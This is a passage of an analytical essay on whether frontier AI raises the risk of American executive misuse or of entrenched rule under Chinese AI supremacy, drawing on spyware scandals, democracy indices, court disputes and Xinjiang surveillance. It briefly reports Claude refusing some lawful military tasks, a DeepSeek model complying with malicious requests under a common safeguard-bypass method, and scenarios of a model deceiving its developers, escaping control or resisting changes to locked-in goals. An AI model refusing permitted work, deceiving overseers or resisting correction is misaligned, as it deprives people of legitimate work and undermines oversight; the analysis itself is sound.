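| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 2% | 8% | 18% | 33% |

The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous, but the risk depends a great deal on who is in office. If the yearly risk is 0.25% for eight years and 9% for two, it averages 2%, and the ten-year total is 19%, almost the same as before. But nearly all of that risk falls in the two bad years, so a company deciding whether to sign a contract in one of them should use 9% for that year, not the average.

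### Elected governments with powerful spyware

The sale of phone spyware may be the nearest precedent for supplying elected governments with frontier AI. Pegasus, made by Israel's NSO Group, can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone without the owner noticing. NSO says that it sells only to governments and that its contracts limit them to pursuing terrorists and serious criminals. Five elected governments have faced scandals over spyware. Each either bought Pegasus or is accused by critics of using it or a similar product.

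| Country | What is established | What remains in dispute | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone hacked Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019, the year he ran the opposition's election campaign. The justice minister later said that agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people from 2017 to 2022. | How many of the 578 were political targets | The ruling party lost power in 2023, and parliament opened an inquiry. |
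| Hungary | Amnesty International found Pegasus on the phones of investigative journalists. A senior ruling-party politician admitted that the interior ministry had bought it. | The government called its surveillance lawful. | The ruling party won again in 2022 and lost in 2026. |
| Greece | The intelligence service, which reports to the prime minister, tapped the phone of Nikos Androulakis, soon to be an opposition leader. Someone also tried to infect it with Predator, a rival to Pegasus. | The government denies using Predator. | The intelligence chief and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned in 2022. Their party won in 2023. |
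| India | Amnesty found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and of a strategist who worked for opposition parties. | The government has never confirmed buying it. A committee of the Supreme Court found malware on 5 of 29 phones but could not identify it as Pegasus. | The ruling party lost its majority in 2024 but stayed in office. |
| Spain | Citizen Lab found that at least 65 people connected with Catalonia's independence movement had been targets of spyware. The government acknowledged watching 18 of them, with a judge's approval. | Who targeted the others | The head of the intelligence service lost her job in 2022. |

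The Polish case is the clearest. During the campaign, state television also broadcast doctored versions of messages from Brejza's phone. The evidence against the Indian government is much weaker because it rests on who the targets were, not on any official record.

Five scandals do not give a rate of misuse, because nobody compiles a list of governments that bought spyware and did not misuse it. For Europe, a rough denominator comes from NSO, which told a European Parliament inquiry that it had sold to agencies in 14 EU countries. If Poland, Hungary and Spain are among the 14, then about a fifth of these countries are known to have used the spyware in ways that affected political opponents or journalists, or face strong evidence that they did. The true share could well be higher, because victims usually learn of the spyware only if a specialist examines their phone. The known share would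 be lower if Spain were excluded on the grounds that a judge approved the surveillance it has admitted.

A Spanish judge approved the surveillance of the 18 targets, and a Greek prosecutor approved the tap on Androulakis. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, later said the tap was legal but wrong. Under a clause like the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes", a supplier would have had no grounds to object in either case. NSO's stricter terms did little more to stop abuses. Outside researchers and journalists exposed the abuses, mostly years after they began.

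None of the five governments has used spyware to make its rule permanent. Polish voters removed their government, and Hungarian voters did the same after 16 years. V-Dem had stopped classing Hungary and India as democracies before the allegations became public, so the spyware was at least partly a result of democratic decline. These cases suggest that an elected government with a powerful surveillance tool is fairly likely to use it on its opponents, but much less likely to escape its checks as a result.

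### What the indices record for the United States

On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which gives weight to courts, legislatures and civil liberties, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, leaving it 51st of 179 countries. In a statement on the data, V-Dem calls this the country's largest one-year drop since 1789. Only 36 of 25,464 yearly scores worldwide record a larger fall. The margin of uncertainty for 2025 runs from 0.51 to 0.62, so even the top of the range is a steep decline. According to V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026), the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years.

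The largest drops were in oversight of the executive, the rule of law and freedom of expression. These are the checks that domestic executive misuse would have to weaken. Election scores hardly changed, mainly because V-Dem rates elections only in the years they take place. The 2025 scores are therefore still based on the November 2024 vote.

On the Electoral Democracy Index, the measure that Boese and colleagues used, the United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74. That drop of 0.1 is exactly the minimum that counts as a decline in their data. The country therefore barely qualifies for the group in which four in five democracies broke down. Slightly more favorable ratings would have kept it out, so it would be rash to apply the 80% rate to it without adjustment.

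V-Dem's score for the United States fell by nearly a quarter, but two other measures fell by less than 4%. Between 2024 and 2025, Freedom House lowered its score from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10, according to figures compiled by Pew Research Center.

More recent figures come from Bright Line Watch, which asks American political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The group's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* notes that the average stayed between 60 and 70 in 23 surveys during Trump's first term and Biden's presidency. The average then dropped from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025 and had climbed back to 60, the bottom of its earlier range, by July 2026, according to the group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026).

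All these scores depend on judgement, which Andrew Little and Anne Meng have criticised. Their paper *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) looks at things anyone can count, such as how often incumbents lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and finds little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggest that the experts who supply the ratings may have become harsher, perhaps because the news is full of stories about dying democracies. In a published comment, Treisman largely agrees that the evidence of decline is weak and offers reasons why people might overestimate the danger.

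Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help to run V-Dem, replied that measures based on countable events miss much of what matters. A ruler who bullies newspapers into silence may never need to jail an editor or cancel a vote. They also looked for signs that V-Dem's experts had become harsher over time and found none. One of V-Dem's safeguards is to have several experts, typically five or more, rate each item independently. This protects against one eccentric rater but not against a mood they all share.

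Little and Meng were writing about a gentle worldwide trend, which a small shift in the experts' standards could fully explain. Such a shift is less likely to have produced the American drop, which was three times as large as any other country's that year. It could have exaggerated the drop, though, and the milder readings from Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit are some evidence that it did.

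### What the executive has done

The Department of Homeland Security's use of subpoenas to try to identify people who criticised immigration enforcement remains the plainest evidence against the executive. The department can issue these administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval, and a person who never hears about one cannot contest it. In several cases the department withdrew the demand after the account's owner went to court, which spared those critics but meant that no judge ruled on the practice.

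Trump has also directed federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress requests information about their work, according to a news item alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. If a committee asked an AI developer with a federal contract how an agency was using the company's model, the president's staff would learn of the question before Congress had an answer.

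In October 2026, Gizmodo reported, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. If Clayton holds both jobs, one official who answers to the president will oversee the spy agencies and much of the government's work on advanced AI, which would make misuse easier to organise. But a president who only wanted to coordinate the government's scattered AI work might well have made the same appointment, so it should raise the estimated likelihood of misuse only slightly.

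### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon says the dispute has nothing to do with spying on Americans. In February 2026 its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no interest in using AI for it. The department also argues that elected officials and the people they appoint should decide among lawful uses. Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms. This argument is serious, since most people would not want a missile manufacturer to decide which wars its missiles could be used in.

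Its other argument is about reliability. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the department, the case record describes Claude refusing some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. A commander who cannot predict whether a model will do a lawful task has a real problem, whatever the reasons for the refusal.

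Anthropic says that when the department demanded to use Claude for any lawful purpose in September 2025, the company dropped every restriction except its two prohibitions. On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, 2026). The label stops other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

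The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that officials wanted to make a "public example" of the company for its "arrogance". On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found the department's fears reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that openly enforcing a restriction is not the kind of risk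 the law covers.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

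The dispute is weak evidence that the Pentagon wants to watch Americans. OpenAI, which signed an agreement with the department just as the talks with Anthropic collapsed, said that its contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance. If so, the department was refusing to let a private company decide what counts as a breach. But Parnell's assurance does not cover lawful surveillance, such as searches of purchased records.

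The dispute is better evidence of how this executive treats a supplier that refuses its demands. If the department had only doubted Claude's reliability, it could have let the contract lapse and bought another model. The department can reply that a contractor's use of Claude would expose it to the same unreliability, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this. But Judge Lin found that the motive was to punish, and whichever court is right about that, other companies will have noticed the consequences of refusing. This affects the likelihood of misuse because a supplier's refusal is one of the checks that a president would have to get past.

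### Court rulings and compliance

Courts have often ruled against the administration, and its record of obeying them is mixed. On 17 November the D.C. Circuit stopped the Pentagon from discharging transgender troops who had sued, while the government asks the Supreme Court to take the case. Such victories can be narrow. This order covers 27 people, according to their lawyers, and the Supreme Court had earlier let the ban take effect for everyone else (Associated Press, *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops*, 2026). Two weeks later the full D.C. Circuit left in place a ruling that lets the administration expand fast-track deportations, although four of its judges said the government's own disclosures had undermined the facts behind that ruling (Lotshaw, *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*, 2026).

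A ruling restrains a president only if officials carry it out. In July 2025 the Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration. It found that in about a third of them, plaintiffs or judges had accused officials of defying or frustrating the court. In January 2026 Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, listed 96 orders that the immigration agency ICE had violated in 74 cases. Many of the orders concerned individual detainees, and some violations may have resulted from disorganization more than policy.

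Judges have started to rely less on the government's promises. When the Pentagon promised to keep the records of a panel called Project Meridian, Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered it to keep them anyway. According to Defense Daily, she said the department was asking for trust without verification.

Still, the administration has generally appealed, delayed or complied in part, rather than announcing that the courts have no authority over it. Slow and partial compliance is a form of executive aggrandizement, the third rung of the domestic ladder. An open refusal to obey the Supreme Court would mean the country was close to the fourth.

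### The elections of November 2026

The 2026 midterm elections, the most important test so far, went better than many people had expected, and that should lower the estimate of how likely misuse is. Bright Line Watch's *U.S. democracy before the 2026 midterms* (2026), based on an October survey of 492 political scientists, describes growing concern that the federal government would interfere or that Trump would call the election stolen.

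The administration had tried to shape the vote. CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), an assessment by an alliance of civil society groups, says the federal government amassed voter data, ran error-prone citizenship checks and tried to restrict postal voting. The Justice Department tried to seize the states' voter rolls. An AI system could use such data and checks to challenge voters' registrations in bulk, but they don't prove that anyone was building such a system.

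Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and about 255 of the 435 in the House, according to Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*. Trump said he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results, according to International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026). Federal agents did not show up in force at polling places. In WAMC's *After the 'blue wave,' what is the state of American democracy?* (2026), Robert Shapiro, a political scientist at Columbia University, gives much of the credit to the Constitution for putting the states in charge of elections, a decentralisation he calls crucial.

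Scholars disagree about how reassuring the midterm was. Frances Lee, who had predicted an ordinary midterm, told John Sides that her optimism had been too cautious (*What the midterm showed about American democracy*, Sides and Lee 2026). She said turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century and gerrymandering did not save the ruling party. McFaul (*Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, 2026) thinks Trump's autocratic project is now winding down, though he lists purges in the military, the FBI and the Justice Department among the damage. He also quotes Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who wrote a month before the election that the country had crossed into competitive authoritarianism, a system in which elections are real but the government tilts them in its favour.

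Levitsky credits the lawyers who challenged the administration's moves and the courts that often blocked them. In the same broadcast, Langfitt's *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms* (2026), Brendan Nyhan of Bright Line Watch offers a less comforting explanation, that the margin was too large to deny. The New Republic's *Democrats Won. Democracy Still Hasn’t* (2026) points to gerrymandering in Texas, where most voters backed Democrats but the party won only 14 of the state's 38 House seats. With a smaller national swing, such maps could have kept Republicans in control of the House.

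Nyhan also observes that voters were mainly punishing Trump for the economy and the war in Iran, not for his treatment of democratic institutions. Elections are a strong check on an unpopular president but may do little to restrain a popular one who abuses his power. Trump's own office was also not at stake, so the United States still has not seen how this administration would respond to a narrow loss of the presidency. When Trump lost narrowly in 2020, he tried to overturn the result.

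From January, a hostile Congress will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold funding. These powers lower the risk over the next two years more than over the next ten.

### How far AI should raise the historical rate

The historical rates don't account for AI. Every government in the data needed people, who can refuse orders, to do work that AI may soon do without refusing. But those governments also used the new technologies of their day, from card indexes to spyware, so the rates already reflect some improvement in the tools of repression.

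The yearly risk is the chance that a leader makes a serious attempt to escape the checks on his power, multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a rich, old democracy faces a serious attempt in 2.5% of years and one attempt in five succeeds, which gives a yearly risk of 0.5%. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, the risk would rise by half, to 0.75%. If AI made every attempt succeed, the risk would be five times as high, at 2.5%. Any larger increase would require more frequent attempts, which is possible if success looks easier.

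If Boese's figure is the better guide, AI has much less room to make things worse, because attempts that have already done serious damage succeed 80% of the time and even perfect tools could raise that rate by only a quarter. AI would then matter mainly before a decline becomes serious and after democracy has broken down, and its effect after a breakdown may be more important. About half of past declines turned around, often because an election went against the rulers, as in Poland, or because their own side deserted them. A government that can watch every opponent and needs few loyal staff is less vulnerable to both. If AI cut the recovery rate from a half to a quarter, the risk of a lasting loss of democracy would rise by 50% even if breakdowns became no more common.

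For the United States in late 2026, it seems reasonable to assume that AI multiplies the yearly risk of democratic breakdown by about 1.5. AI can already do much of the paperwork of repression, but it cannot replace police or soldiers. Opposition lawyers and journalists can use the same commercial models, which offsets part of the executive's advantage. A multiplier of three or more would be easier to defend once autonomous systems could make arrests or control crowds.

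The base rate is harder to choose than the multiplier. Someone persuaded by Treisman and reassured by the midterms might start from 0.5% a year, while someone more impressed by V-Dem's scores and the defiance of court orders might start from 2%. The multiplier raises these to 0.75% and 3% a year, or about 7% and 26% over ten years. If only a quarter of breakdowns were reversed, the ten-year chance of a lasting one would be about 5% or 20%. These figures are illustrations, and even a lasting loss of democracy is not the same as lock-in.

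Published probabilities range from Przeworski's one in two million to the blogger's 1% a year, and neither takes AI into account. Expert surveys cover particular events. In Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump’s America* (2025), political scientists gave fairly low probabilities to the most serious steps, such as suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. The same group's midterm forecasts were too pessimistic on at least one point, since most had expected prominent Republicans to deny the result.

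Less severe forms of misuse are much more likely. About a fifth of NSO's known European customers appear to have used its spyware against opponents or journalists, even though it is expensive and works on one phone at a time. AI that searches records is cheaper, can monitor everyone at once and leaves no trace on the victim's phone. American unions have already accused two federal departments of using it to monitor critics. The chance that some federal agency will do this over the next ten years, a period with at least two presidential elections, is probably well above half.

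## How bad each outcome would be

A likely harm can matter less than an unlikely one if the unlikely one is much worse. Four measures of severity apply to both dangers: how many people an outcome affects, how deeply it represses them, how far it spreads to other countries, and how hard it is to undo. They combine roughly as

harm = people affected (at home and abroad) × depth × years.

Depth runs from 0, for no loss of freedom, to 1, for total control of a person's life. The number of years depends on how easily people can remove the regime. A regime with the same chance q of ending each year lasts 1/q years on average. A 2% yearly chance gives an average of 50 years, and a 0.01% chance gives 10,000.

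The number of people affected varies much less than the number of years, since the world has only about 24 times as many people as the United States. If either outcome could become close to permanent, permanence matters more than anything else in the formula. Someone who gives less weight to people in the distant future would cap the number of years, which would make the other measures count for more.

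### Policing and censorship in China

The best evidence of how far AI-supported repression can go comes from Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and lists people for officers to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's app in 2019 and found that it treated people as suspicious if they used too much electricity or often avoided the front door.

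According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the same year, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and detained another 706 as criminals. Outside estimates of the total number in the camps reach a million or more. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity.

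The repression in Xinjiang is strong evidence of what the Chinese Communist Party is willing to do, but weaker evidence of what AI adds. Anthropic cites it as repression on a scale that people alone could not achieve, which is only partly right. Stalin's police imprisoned millions using paper files, and the Xinjiang campaign also needed a great many people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 advertisements for security jobs there in roughly a year. Software helped officials decide whom to detain, but guards still had to run the camps.

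Language models could add more, because they can read what people write and help with paperwork that used to need trained staff. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes their spread through policing, courts and prisons. Beijing is encouraging courts to use AI to draft documents and recommend verdicts and sentences, which could make it harder for defence lawyers to appeal. The state is also paying for models that monitor text, audio and video in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages too poorly for that purpose, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets.

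The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the ASPI study, which relies heavily on procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements. Those sources are good evidence of what officials want to buy but poor evidence of how well it works. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for censors and concluded that, although AI now does much of the work, companies still need people to judge what is politically or culturally sensitive.

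Chinese regulators also control what models can learn and say. Under a national standard, developers must reject any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content. They must also test each model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the registration that the government requires before a public launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

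In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused to answer 30% to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0% to 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. These gaps narrowed on less sensitive questions, so Pan and Xu conclude that differences in technology or markets cannot fully explain them. Inaccurate answers may do more harm than refusals, because a user who gets a refusal knows that something is missing.

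### What facial recognition does to unrest

It is hard to test whether such tools keep a government in power, because police buy more of them where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might find the most protest where there is the most facial recognition, even if the technology reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) gets around this problem by using the weather, which police cannot control. Some weather makes unrest more likely, particularly on days when there is already unrest elsewhere in China. If facial recognition works, the same weather should lead to less unrest where police have bought more of it.

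The study covers 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020. It matches them by prefecture, the level of government below the province, with contracts between security agencies and facial recognition companies. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it normally varies), purchases of the technology rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. One standard deviation more of the technology then cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by a quarter, so weather that would have brought four extra incidents brought about three.

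Combining the software with high-resolution cameras cut the effect by about half, but cameras alone did not reduce it. AI purchases by bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect. This counts against the idea that well-run places both buy more technology and have fewer protests. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it is significant only at the 10% level, a fairly weak standard.

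Two other findings are relevant to how long such a regime might last. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought the technology, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks, which fits the idea that AI reduces a ruler's need for willing people. Companies that won a contract after a period of unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore funded better technology, some of which could support more repression.

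Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. A fall of a quarter helps the police but comes nowhere near making revolt impossible. However, the data end in 2020 and concern facial recognition software. A system that could also read messages and identify protest organisers might do considerably more.

### Exports and Beijing's aims

Surveillance technology is also the clearest case of AI repression spreading from China to other countries. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215. China's sales leaned towards less democratic governments. After allowing for the pattern in its other high-technology exports, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 22 percentage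 points more likely than a mature democracy to buy from China, with a margin of error running from roughly 2 to 42 points. American sales did not show this tilt.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance cameras from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair around the same time. The timing doesn't show that the cameras caused the decline, since a government that is cracking down may both buy cameras and harass the opposition. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no such decline. The technology seems to help governments that already want to repress people, but it has not been enough to end a healthy democracy.

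Chinese censorship can reach other countries even if China sells them nothing. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that much of the Chinese text available for training comes from state-controlled media. This influence does not depend on China leading in AI, so a longer American lead would do little to remove it.

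This evidence is a weak guide to what Beijing would do with supremacy. Xinjiang shows how the Party treats people it governs and considers a threat. The exports show what Chinese companies will sell, often at the buyer's request. A government that buys a camera network from Huawei still runs its own country. American companies have made nearly as many deals for similar technology, though in fewer countries, and few people take those deals as evidence that Washington wants to set up police states abroad.

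China's foreign policy is a better guide to how it would treat other countries. Beijing restricted Australian exports in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021. It also pursues exiles, and Ryan and colleagues report plans to use the minority-language systems on people in countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. These cases suggest that China's terms would include silence about Taiwan and Xinjiang, favourable trade, and help in finding dissidents, but they don't suggest that it plans to govern distant countries such as Brazil.

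Finland lived under terms of this kind during the Cold War. It held free elections and kept a market economy, but its politicians and newspapers avoided offending Moscow. Moscow considered Czechoslovakia part of its own bloc, and sent in tanks when it tried to reform in 1968. Taiwan would have good reason to fear treatment like Czechoslovakia's from a dominant China, while countries further away might get something closer to Finland's. A government's aims can also grow with its power, and Beijing has never had enough power to show what it would demand of the whole world. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that the whole world would be repressed as severely as Xinjiang.

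### Whether the Party would be more careful about AI itself

A Chinese lead might be less dangerous in one respect. Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the Party's preoccupation with control would extend to AI. The Party tolerates no rival, and an AI that nobody could control would be a rival. Shih expects the Party to have people in companies and government agencies watching for this danger. On this view, a more suspicious and power-hungry Party would stop a risky project sooner.

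Chinese policy gives the argument some support. The government already requires AI services to register before launch, and by holding up H200 purchases it has shown that it will slow its own laboratories for other priorities. But it wrote the rules largely with politics in mind, and a model that avoids every forbidden subject can still be hard to control in other ways.

The main reply is that one-party states are bad at passing bad news upwards. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An official posted to a leading Chinese AI company would have similar reasons to stay quiet if the company's best model started deceiving its developers, especially if reporting it might let the Americans pull ahead. The Party's leaders could be determined to stop an uncontrollable AI and still learn about it too late. An American employee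 who spotted the same problem could go to a newspaper or Congress, although that safeguard would be weaker under a president who had escaped the checks on his power.

Published safety testing also favours the American laboratories. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had released any safety results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

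The American government and Anthropic both compete with the companies they describe, and a laboratory may run tests that it doesn't publish. The DeepSeek result is also about people misusing a model, whereas Shih is worried about a model escaping human control. A company that is careless about misuse could still be careful about control. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to expect that China would handle uncontrollable AI better, and a narrow Chinese lead would pressure both countries' laboratories to hurry. Shih's argument is a reason not to assume that China would do much worse.

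An autocratic American president who had spent years escaping courts and elections would be just as unwilling as a foreign autocrat to give way to an AI, and his officials might be just as afraid to tell him about one that threatened his power.

### Misuse that a country can undo, and rule that it cannot

Most domestic executive misuse would be much less severe than what has happened in Xinjiang. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt civil rights organisations, opponents of the Vietnam War and other groups. It ended after activists broke into an FBI office, stole files and sent them to newspapers. Congress investigated, and in 1978 it passed a law requiring warrants for most national security wiretaps inside the United States. The programme damaged many people's lives, some permanently, but the country was able to expose and end it, then change the law.

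AI would make a programme like this cheaper and larger. Instead of a few thousand activists, it could cover everyone who had ever posted a complaint, and many people who were never targets would stop speaking freely. It might also take longer to discover, since fewer officials would know about it and there might be no paper files to steal. The abuse would still be reversible as long as voters could replace the government and the next one was willing to delete the data, but a new president might find the system useful and keep it.

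Entrenched rule begins when elections can no longer remove the leader or his chosen successors. That would be hard to achieve in the United States, even for a president with excellent AI, because states run the elections and nearly all of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies answer to a state, county or city. States also have their own courts and taxes, so officials who refuse to cooperate can still pay their staff. A president has a limited term and grows old. His allies have their own ambitions and will eventually start to think about who will succeed him.

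Federalism can protect repression as well as freedom. From about the 1890s until 1965, most Southern states kept nearly all Black citizens from voting, and one party ruled with little opposition. Entrenched rule inside a democracy therefore has an American precedent. Pressure from a mass movement and the federal government ended it, but a national autocrat would face no higher government.

Such a president's power abroad would depend on how far the United States leads in frontier AI. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell to only a small group of autocracies. Governments outside that group would have hardly any other supplier. A president who answered to nobody could threaten to cut off the models that a country's hospitals, banks and armed forces rely on, and he would have the best cyber forces in the world. Other democracies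 could still elect their own leaders, but they would have to be careful not to offend him, as Finland was careful not to offend the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

The US government already has milder tools of this kind. After it imposed sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court in 2025, one of them, Nicolas Guillou, told *Le Monde* that he had lost his accounts with American companies such as Amazon and PayPal. A government order and corporate compliance departments were enough to do this without AI.

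| | Chinese supremacy without conquest | Reversible misuse in the US | Entrenched American rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Possibly most of the world | Thousands of direct targets, and many more who keep quiet | About 340 million at home |
| Depth | Light in distant countries, perhaps severe in Taiwan | Severe for some targets, mild for most people | Loss of self-government, with severe treatment of opponents |
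| Spread | Wide by definition | Little | Wide if the US also holds the lead |
| Ease of undoing it | Depends on rivals catching up | An election may be enough | Needs a revolt, a split among the rulers or a reforming successor |

The rough totals below illustrate how much the harm depends on each regime's reach abroad. Suppose Chinese supremacy lasts 50 years and the 6.9 billion people outside China lose either 1% or 5% of their freedom. Suppose an entrenched American ruler lasts 30 years and takes away half of Americans' freedom. If he also holds the lead in frontier AI, suppose the 8 billion people outside the United States lose the same 1% or 5%. The totals are in billions of person-years, each weighted by the share of freedom lost.

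| Loss of freedom abroad | Chinese supremacy | American ruler, no reach abroad | American ruler with the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5 | 5.1 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 17.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |

All these inputs are illustrative. They leave out the 1.4 billion people of China, who already live under the Party and whose government could probably tighten its control with near-frontier models. In the table, Chinese supremacy is far worse than entrenched rule in the United States only if the American ruler's power stops at the border and China's terms are harsh. If China's terms are mild, or the American ruler has the AI lead, the two outcomes are about equally bad or the American one is worse.

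### How lock-in would work

Those figures are based on the assumption that both regimes end within a few decades. Lock-in could make them last longer, and two works describe how it could happen.

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of life, have not lasted longer. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed from within after their founding rulers died and were succeeded by people less committed to the old methods. Contact with freer and richer countries also made it harder for the elite to keep believing in the system. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that would solve the problem of succession, for instance by extending a ruler's life or screening people for disloyalty, and about a world government that would leave no freer country for comparison.

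In "The Totalitarian Threat", Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. These are one person's guesses, made long before language models, but the 250-fold difference reflects the sensible idea that a dictatorship is much easier to escape while other kinds of country exist.

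*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could remove the need for a successor. A ruler would write down his goals, or store a detailed record of his judgement, and train AI systems to pursue them. The systems would do the work of the army, police and civil service. They would not age, and their operators could compare them with stored originals and reset any that had changed. If this institution was stronger than every possible challenger, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years, or plausibly trillions.

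Error correction makes such long periods conceivable. Suppose that each copy of the goals has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between inspections, and that the system uses the version found in most copies. The chance of a corrupted majority is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Repairing the bad copies after each inspection keeps errors from accumulating. Human institutions have nothing comparable, because even a party that prints its founder's words for a century cannot stop each generation from reading them differently.

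The arithmetic works only if the errors are independent. A flaw that every copy shares, such as a security hole or a mistake in the original training, would remain however many times the copies were compared. Goals also have to cover situations their author never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that AI could work out what the author would have wanted, perhaps by consulting a simulation of his brain, which nobody can currently build.

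Their argument also requires AI that reliably does what its owner intends, for longer than any machine has ever run. If developers cannot build that, the more likely failure is loss of control, in which case no human would rule. A dictator also might not want lock-in, because making his goals permanent would require giving AI systems the power to resist anyone who later tried to change those goals, including himself.

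Finnveden and colleagues mainly argue that lock-in would be feasible, which doesn't make it likely. Lock-in could also preserve something good, such as a constitution that bans torture. But their argument makes it less reassuring that every tyranny so far has ended, because those tyrannies depended on people who died and could change their minds.

### Whether the worst cases are the same

At worst, either risk ends with one ruler whose AI nobody can resist. Whether that ruler is Chinese or American could matter in several ways, though many people who worry about domestic misuse conclude that it makes no difference.

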